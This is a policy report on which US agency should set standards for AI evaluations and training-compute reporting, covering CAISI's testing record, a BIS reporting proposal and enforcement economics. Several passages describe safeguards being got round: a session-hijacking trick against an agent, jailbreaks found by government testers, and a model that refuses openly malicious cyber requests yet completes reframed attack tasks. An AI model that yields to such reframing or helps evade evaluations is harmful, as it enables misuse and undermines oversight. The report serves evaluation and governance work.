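# Which agency should set technical standards for AI evaluations and compute reporting

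## What has to be decided, and how to judge an answer

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon. Governments increasingly base their rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on the results of these tests. They also rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both need a technical standard, which is a written specification of how to measure something, precise enough for two people to apply it the same way. By December 2026, the US Congress had not decided who should write these standards.

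Suppose a developer announces that its new model passed a test for biological-weapons risk and took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The first claim depends on choices somebody made in advance about which questions the test contains, how many attempts the model gets at each, whether it may search the web, and what score counts as a fail. The second depends on what the developer counts, since it could leave out abandoned training runs, later fine-tuning, or the computing an older model used to write training text for the new one. If a law's duties begin at 10^26 operations, the counting rule may decide whether the law applies.

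When the developer makes all of these choices itself, passing an evaluation means little more than that the developer is satisfied. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that self-checking was the default for companies that build models and for those that deploy them. Independent checks, where they existed, took place at certification and seldom during development.

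### Four jobs, and how far to separate them

The four jobs to assign are writing the standard, running the tests, checking that developers follow the rules, and punishing those that don't. One agency can do all four, or each can go to a different body. Much of the disagreement over institutions is about which jobs to combine.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would divide the work among separate bodies. Lawmakers would decide which risks need a test, standards bodies would write the methods, and licensed private verifiers would do the testing. Another body would license and discipline the verifiers but do no testing itself. A verifier's findings would be only evidence, and regulators, courts and insurers would decide how to act on them. The scheme is a reaction to cases like credit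 ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. Kalkar and colleagues concede that many of the bodies they describe do not yet exist.

An older argument for separation concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, McBride (2024) warned that if NIST tested particular AI systems, interested parties would try to influence the results, and its reputation for neutral measurement would suffer. His evidence was thin. He relied on anonymously sourced press reports that NIST staff had threatened to resign over a political appointment, which was a personnel dispute and involved no tampering with tests. NIST nevertheless now houses a testing office, the Center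 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has expertise but no power to compel.

Writing tests is also hard to separate from running them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between the two sometimes blurs. People who write tests find out whether they work by trying them on models, and a body that never did so would have to rely on second-hand reports of how its tests performed.

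*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that evaluators who design tests but cannot run them are at most partly independent. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators with authority over test design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Twelve projects are a small sample, and a US agency would be far richer than most of these evaluators. But even a well-funded agency remains dependent if the developer decides what access to grant. It therefore looks more valuable to separate the tester from the body that punishes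 than from the author of the test.

### Three kinds of body

A dedicated regulator is a public authority that a legislature creates to oversee AI, with legal power to make and enforce rules. An existing agency is one that a legislature set up for another field, such as export control or banking supervision, and that later receives AI duties. A standards body writes technical standards, usually by consensus among experts and companies, and cannot punish anyone. Many proposals mix the three.

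In the United States the early debate was mostly about the first two. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from a US policy group, listed three possible homes for an AI authority. A standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place, but would cost the most and take the longest to set up. An office inside the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission could start sooner and use its host's legal powers, but the host's existing mission might distort the new one. A unit in the Executive Office of the President would be neutral between departments but could not regulate. The memo also compared staffing options, including permanent officials, fellows on loan from industry and universities, and outside contractors. Permanent staff would be costly and might fall behind the industry, while borrowed experts would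 know the industry but have conflicts of interest. The memo gave no role to private standards bodies, and it envisaged case-by-case reviews of high-consequence *uses* of AI, led by sector regulators, whereas most of the current bills deal with the models themselves.

Those bodies matter because their documents can acquire legal force. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) explains that a voluntary standard does not bind anyone by itself, but a legislature or agency can make it binding by referring to it in a law or regulation (incorporation by reference). IACET (2026), an accreditor of training providers, says that a customer can also write the standard into a contract, and a government or company can require it in its purchasing rules. Government purchasing rules could reach AI developers without any new statute, but only those that want to sell to the government.

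US federal policy pushes agencies to use private standards wherever feasible. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide from ANSI, the institute that coordinates American private standards, describes how heavily agencies can rely on them. An agency relies on a standard most heavily when it adopts it unchanged, as the workplace-safety regulator did with the National Electrical Code. More often, it uses the standard as a draft, amends it and puts the result out for public comment. It may also accept the standard as one way of complying, treat it only as advice, or decide that voluntary compliance is good enough and make no rule. A proposal that NIST should write the standard is therefore incomplete without a choice among these legal roles. A rule that cites a standard may also name a particular edition, which is a minor nuisance for wiring but could oblige AI developers to keep running a test that every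 new model passes or every new model fails.

### Capacity, and a science that is still young

Any candidate can be judged by its capacity, the enforceability of its rules, and its accountability. Capacity means enough skilled staff, pay that keeps them, access to the models, secure facilities for dangerous tests, and the ability to revise a standard quickly. Adan and colleagues cite a published minimum for credible independent testing, under which evaluators need at least to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to see its internal workings, with enough time and computing power to explore. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months. Government rulemaking is slower than that. Private committees may be a little faster than government, since ANSI reports that staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission often find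 voluntary standards faster and cheaper than regulations. But ANSI has an interest in that conclusion, and its examples are gas water heaters and window safety rather than AI.

Speed matters because tests become less useful over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It saturates when the best models' scores are so close together, and so near the highest level yet seen, that they no longer distinguish the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks using the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which the study classifies as high saturation.

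That count depends on a convention. Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the method counts this one as having only 100 questions, the square root of the true number. The gap is then about half a standard error, and the index is 0.78. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the same gap is almost five standard errors, and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that counting every question left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. So the finding that some benchmarks are far more saturated than others is robust, but the "nearly half" figure is less so. Some institution must therefore choose a rule even for judging when a test has stopped working.

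Keeping the questions secret does not obviously help. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because their sample included only four private ones. Developers also move on to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a reported score on MMLU, once the standard test of general knowledge, but warns that a developer may also drop a test for strategic reasons. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer dropped a test for strategic reasons or to move on to a harder one. A standard that fixed the list of tests to report would remove that doubt.

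A standard also has to address the uncertainty in a single result, for which reliable estimates are rarely available, according to Akhtar and colleagues. On a 100-question test of dangerous knowledge with the danger line at 50, a model that scored 48 would pass because it was below the line, but the 95% margin of error would be roughly ten points either way. A usable standard has to specify whether the developer or the public bears that uncertainty, which is a choice about acceptable risk that statisticians cannot make on their own.

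Finally, developers change a model after the test by adjusting it, attaching new tools to it and altering the software around it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version of a model in one setting, and would separate requirements that testers can already measure reliably from those that must wait for better methods. Both proposals assume that the body setting the standard keeps working on it after publication.

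### Enforceability, or the chance of being caught

Enforceability here means the chance that somebody detects a breach that a company is trying to hide. The economist Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put the deterrent as a product: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine weighs, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. A rule therefore deters a company that calculates in this way only if

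p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from India's data-protection law, with illustrative figures. Compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year. Not complying risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, with a 15% chance that a data breach occurs and the authority sanctions it. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, so the firm complies, as it would at any probability above about 2.9%. The fine is large enough, so compliance depends on whether the authority has the resources to detect violations.

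Frontier AI is probably a harder case, because a skipped test is less likely to be discovered than leaked data. If releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million to its developer, and an omitted test has a one-in-fifty chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the omission. A legislature could set such a penalty, but Stigler gives reasons for caution. If small and grave offences both carry the maximum penalty, an offender has no reason to stop at the small one, so a ruinous fine for a late report would leave no additional penalty to deter concealment. Authorities also punish some innocent parties by mistake, and larger penalties make those mistakes more harmful. Becker adds that people with judicial experience generally think offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, though he knew of no theory that explained why.

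A company that breaks the rules repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each skipped test has a 2% chance of being detected, a company that skips twenty has about a one-in-three chance of being caught at least once. By the same arithmetic, as Stigler saw, an offender who acts rarely and for high stakes has the advantage, such as a company that buries one alarming result before an important launch.

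Several features of the industry keep p low. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff use it, when an inspector cannot buy and test it. Developers that admit outside assessors can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible.

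An authority also cannot make up for a blind spot by watching something else more closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a company hiding a violation will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a system of checks detects violations about as well as its weakest part. This is a simplification, since the weakest route may be expensive to use, but it is still a reason not to record training compute exactly while taking the developer's word for the test results. Kalkar and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to let a tester report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

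### Accountability

Accountability covers who appoints the body's leaders, who funds it, who reviews its decisions and can overrule them, and what it must publish. A body can easily meet a publishing requirement with figures that reveal little about results. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies justify their budgets by counting activity. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. A reader could not tell from these figures how many labels were false. The same complaint would apply to an AI office that published only the number of models it had tested.

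Private standards bodies could be captured by industry. Coglianese notes that businesses create these bodies and control their decisions, and may use that power at the public's expense. They also hold copyright in their standards, so people may have to pay to read a text that has become law. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill, the Pro Codes Act, that would confirm the copyright but require free access online.

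Making an agency more accountable can also reduce its capacity. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that licenses verifiers from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, any of which could leave it without the staff it needs. But elected officials correct an agency's mistakes mainly through its appointments and budget. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could work at the speed of the private sector, with the government giving final approval to its standards. How well that would work depends on how long approval takes, because a standard for models that developers replace every two months could spend much of its useful life awaiting approval.

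## The US testing centre CAISI: expertise without power to compel

CAISI, a US government office, already writes and runs AI evaluations. It has respected testers and early access to some unreleased models, but it cannot require companies to share them, and companies do not have to act on its findings.

### NIST and the preference for private standards

CAISI belongs to NIST, a part of the Commerce Department that has maintained the country's units of measurement since 1901. NIST sells reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments, and publishes technical guidance in fields from fire safety to cybersecurity. It is not a regulator, but a statute can make its documents binding. An information-security law, for instance, requires federal agencies to use its encryption standards.

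The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 is the legal basis for the federal preference for private standards. It requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead of a suitable consensus standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the executive branch for the president. OMB's Circular A-119, which tells agencies how to apply this policy, defines a consensus body as one that has open participation, balanced interests, due process and an appeals process, and that makes decisions by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

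A document that CAISI writes on its own does not meet that definition, even if the public comments on it. This matters less while there are few competing standards, because an agency can write its own standard where no suitable consensus standard exists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Once a private committee publishes a suitable consensus standard, however, an agency that preferred CAISI's method would have to justify the choice, so if Congress wants CAISI's methods to be binding, it would do better to say so in the statute.

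### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to its creation, and its mission included evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, although testing and guidance remained part of the job.

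CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, after an executive order required departments to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains the change in terminology. CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is still in NIST and has much the same duties, so this report uses the older, more familiar name.

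NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists those duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" fits badly with neutral measurement. The list does not mention training compute, so CAISI has no explicit role in setting standards for compute reporting.

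### How a test works

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, in which developers give it access before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give it access to new models before release, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

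Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards. When a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn something about its refusals but very little about the information an attacker could extract by getting past them. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, because a measurement institute does not employ specialists in every kind of weapon. CAISI then gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

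By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the public has seen few of them. Recent published assessments cover Chinese models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can download and run them. CAISI can test these models without an agreement with the developer, and it has no confidential information about them to protect.

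### One assessment, from method to numbers

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example because it gives its settings in detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded it, ran it on its own servers and finished on 8 July. NIST published its summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July. A month from release to publication is fast for a government body, and fast enough even for developers that replace their models every two months.

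To compare models that have not all taken the same tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It scales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve that task about 91% of the time, and a model 200 points above it about 76%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

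The formula assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all, and that a single number can sum up a model's ability. The second assumption fails for a model that is very good at mathematics but poor at programming. CAISI partly allows for this by fitting a separate scale for cyberattack skills, on which GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The individual scores, in per cent, are more revealing than the summary.

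| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held by CAISI | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

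GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by four points on the science test, a gap of about one and a half standard errors that could easily be chance. The gap is 36 points, or about seven standard errors, on PortBench, a test CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on public coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. A buyer or regulator with only the developer's numbers would have overrated the model.

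Developers cannot train on secret questions, but ExploitBench is public and also separates the models widely, so part of the explanation may be that both tests are hard. When the old tests stopped distinguishing between models, somebody had to build or adapt a harder one, and CAISI had the staff to do it.

The assessment also shows how much a score depends on the tester's choices. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, in the software around the model and in the amount of text the model may process. CAISI limits the amount of text by capping a weighted sum of tokens (fragments of words), in which each output token counts in full, each unique input token counts 23%, and the total input counts 2%.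 An attempt with 200,000 output tokens, a million unique input tokens and ten million input tokens in total would use 630,000 weighted tokens, which is within the limit of one million for PortBench but over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A law that only required developers to report a model's score on SWE-Bench would let them make these choices themselves.

Wording matters just as much in tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without the openly malicious framing, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. The model would have passed a standard that required only the first test. Refusals do little to limit misuse of an open model like GLM-5.2, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

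For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models in the table (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with their system-level safeguards, the filters around the public versions, switched off. The refusals trained into the models were still active, so even these scores may understate what the models could do if misused. An outsider could not have switched off the filters without the developers' help, so the baseline for judging a Chinese model depended on voluntary help from two American developers.

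### Money, staff and the British comparison

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an overview in the AI policy publication Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, an amount that had not grown for three years. The rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per specialist, $10 million would pay for 33 specialists if none of it went to computing.

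According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute does similar work with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, but leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. They also suggest the UK institute spends noticeably more per employee, which leaves more for pay and computing power.

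Pay limits CAISI's ability to hire. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that people who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies, and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Rotating staff would bring current knowledge into the centre, but many of its testers would have just left a developer or would hope to join one. In the meantime CAISI depends on a few well-known people. In July 2026 Transformer cited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI and then CAISI's head of AI safety, as proof of the centre's talent. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures, but it named nobody below the level of director.

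Both institutes have found flaws that led companies to change their products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In the same period, the UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to fixes. Anthropic said it had redesigned its defences because government testers found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

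The 2026 record looks more lopsided. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. These documents are an imperfect measure, since the developer decides what goes into them and a finding with security implications might stay private. Still, the UK institute had the same agreements as CAISI and no more legal power over the companies.

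The UK's AI Security Institute has a different standing inside government from CAISI's. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into regulatory regimes and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This suggests that an expert body without legal power can still have influence when people with power want its advice.

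### A year of political interference

CAISI lacked such backing in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The White House had not applied a rule against hiring a developer's former employees to test its models when it chose Burns, though such a rule could be defended. His removal gave staff reason to think that a tester's standing could depend on which company was out of favour.

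The page for the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story that ran in the *Hindustan Times* as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, according to the same story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put that order into effect. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing.

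Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so Fall's departure is weaker evidence of interference than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told its reporter anonymously that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

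The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, a month after the order to stop publishing, so the ban was not absolute. Officials may have lifted it temporarily or made an exception for a Chinese model. In late November, this was still the only assessment among the news items on CAISI's page.

The centre has continued to work on guidance for methods, and on 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models got roughly 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.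 Working with Scale gives a small office more capacity but makes it somewhat less independent, since Meta, which develops models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

As of December 2026, CAISI is run by an acting director who has another full-time job, and it publishes advice on how to test models much more readily than results for particular models. This would be tolerable if CAISI only wrote standards, but it is a serious loss for a tester with no legal powers. Publication was the closest thing it had to a penalty, because a developer that ignores an unpublished warning faces neither a fine nor embarrassment.

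### Whether the tester should stay powerless

One argument for keeping standards in a body like NIST is that it may get better access to models. A company that lends a government tester a model without its filters shows the tester the worst the model can do. If the tester could fine the company, the company's lawyers would probably have the engineers hand over only what the law required. A voluntary partner may also hear about problems that no statute had anticipated, which are common in a young science. The companies appear to value the arrangement. According to the *Wall Street Journal* story, OpenAI pressed officials to preserve CAISI's role, and OpenAI publicly asked for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities.

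But that support is ambiguous evidence, because a developer would welcome a tester that finds its bugs for free and cannot delay its launch, whether or not the tester makes the public safer. The British comparison does not settle whether companies would be less candid with a regulator, because both institutes depend on voluntary access. Voluntary access is also least reliable when a government most needs it, since a developer with an alarming result and an important launch ahead can decline the test or send the model too late for the findings to matter.

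The other traditional argument for withholding regulatory power from CAISI is that it protects the centre's neutrality. The outside pressure that McBride feared did come in 2026, but the best-documented cases came from the White House, and CAISI's lack of regulatory power did not prevent them. If anything, its weakness made it easier to sideline, because its position rested on executive decisions that later officials could reverse and it had no legal duties that anyone could enforce in court.

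The government's decision in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's most capable models is the clearest example of CAISI's advice having little influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers and the evaluations mattered little. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI was also not among the agencies named in a White House programme for reporting software vulnerabilities. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a single federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the standards.

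CAISI's record supports giving another body, rather than CAISI, the power to punish companies, while CAISI supplies the evidence. The law would then have to guarantee access to the models, publication of at least a summary of the results, and a decision-maker who must respond to them, all of which now depend on goodwill.

### Proposals to enlarge or move the centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a bipartisan House bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than the UK institute's funding. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, which Transformer attributes to a House rule that capped what the committee could authorise at $20 million.

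A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since people are reluctant to leave well-paid jobs for an office that could disappear, but an extra $5 million a year would do little to raise salaries. A statute would not by itself have prevented the events of 2026, because a president can dismiss the head of a statutory office, and can tell the office to stop publishing, unless the law also protects the director or orders publication. The bill leaves two harder questions to a study: whether CAISI should have more authority, and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another office in the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors.

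Another way to raise capacity is to put the scientists outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre under the Commerce Department. Universities, non-profits or companies run such centres under long-term government contracts, so the centres can generally pay more than an agency. The laboratory would study the science of AI, identify security risks and support both standards and export controls, and CAISI would provide a base of expertise. The proposal addresses Kratsios's complaint about recruitment better than the House bill does. But the laboratory would have no more power over developers than CAISI has, and it would be accountable to the public only through the department that held its contract.

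Some lawmakers want to move CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War (formerly Defense). According to Transformer, they argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with caution about a profitable product. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience handling secrets. But the move would probably make CAISI less open. CAISI could share its findings with outside researchers largely because it was a civilian agency, and a security department would have more reasons to classify them. If the findings were classified, other laboratories could no longer repeat CAISI's tests and find its mistakes.

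## Compute reports to the US export-control agency

When the US government tried to make developers report their training compute, it gave the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in the Commerce Department but separate from CAISI. BIS licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced chips, and investigates smuggling. In September 2024 it proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and large chip clusters. BIS never finished the rule, but the draft is detailed enough to show what a compute standard has to specify.

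### The 2024 proposal

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Executive Order 14110, the Biden order of October 2023 that also led to CAISI's creation, had required the Commerce Department to collect this information. The power to demand it came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government keep industry ready to supply the military. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier orders had delegated these powers to BIS, which used them to survey defence suppliers.

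BIS therefore had to present AI safety as a matter of industrial supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment would build on the largest models, so the government needed to know whether those models were reliable, how well developers protected them from theft, and what an enemy could do with them. That is an indirect reason to collect safety test results, and it would hardly have covered risks unrelated to national defence.

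A company would email BIS each quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, had acquired a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have to cover the company's training activities and their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. After reporting, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

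BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying with it. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time.

The proposal did not prescribe any tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 paper, points out that even while the executive order was in force, companies never had to run particular evaluations or report particular capabilities. BIS would have received the results of whatever red-teaming each developer had chosen to do, and could not easily have compared results across developers. BIS called the information vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but no one had written those standards.

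### What remains of it

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and there is no public record that it has since issued one or formally withdrawn the proposal. BIS did collect information once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes from the order that governments can administer compute reporting, but acknowledges that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat. A single survey of a few large companies is weak evidence even that governments can administer such reporting.

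In December 2026 developers have no general federal duty to report their training runs. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the June 2026 order allows developers to let the government test models before release, but explicitly creates no mandatory programme or licensing. BIS collects some reports about chips abroad under a rule it issued in November 2026, but these cover who uses the chips and do not state how much compute was used to train a model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a BIS export control on closed model weights that also used the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced that control and has now rescinded it.

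### The arithmetic of the thresholds

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of their peak, the time to reach 10^26 operations is

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. A cluster just large enough to report could therefore train a reportable model in a month. With 10,000 chips the same run would take about 290 days, so the threshold for models would also catch a patient developer with a smaller cluster.

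The condition on links matters because training needs fast connections between chips. The executive order had set the minimum speed at 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising it to 300. Under the BIS text, a company with two groups of 60,000 chips joined by a slower link would have no reportable cluster. It would still have to report a model trained across both groups if the training run was large enough.

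How many chips make a reportable cluster also depends on the number format. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers typically manages about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 50,000 chips are enough. If a newer chip doubles its speed again with 4-bit numbers, 25,000 are enough. The BIS text referred to peak performance "for AI training" but did not specify a format. It did exclude speed gains from sparsity, a technique that lets chipmakers advertise higher speeds by skipping calculations with zeros.

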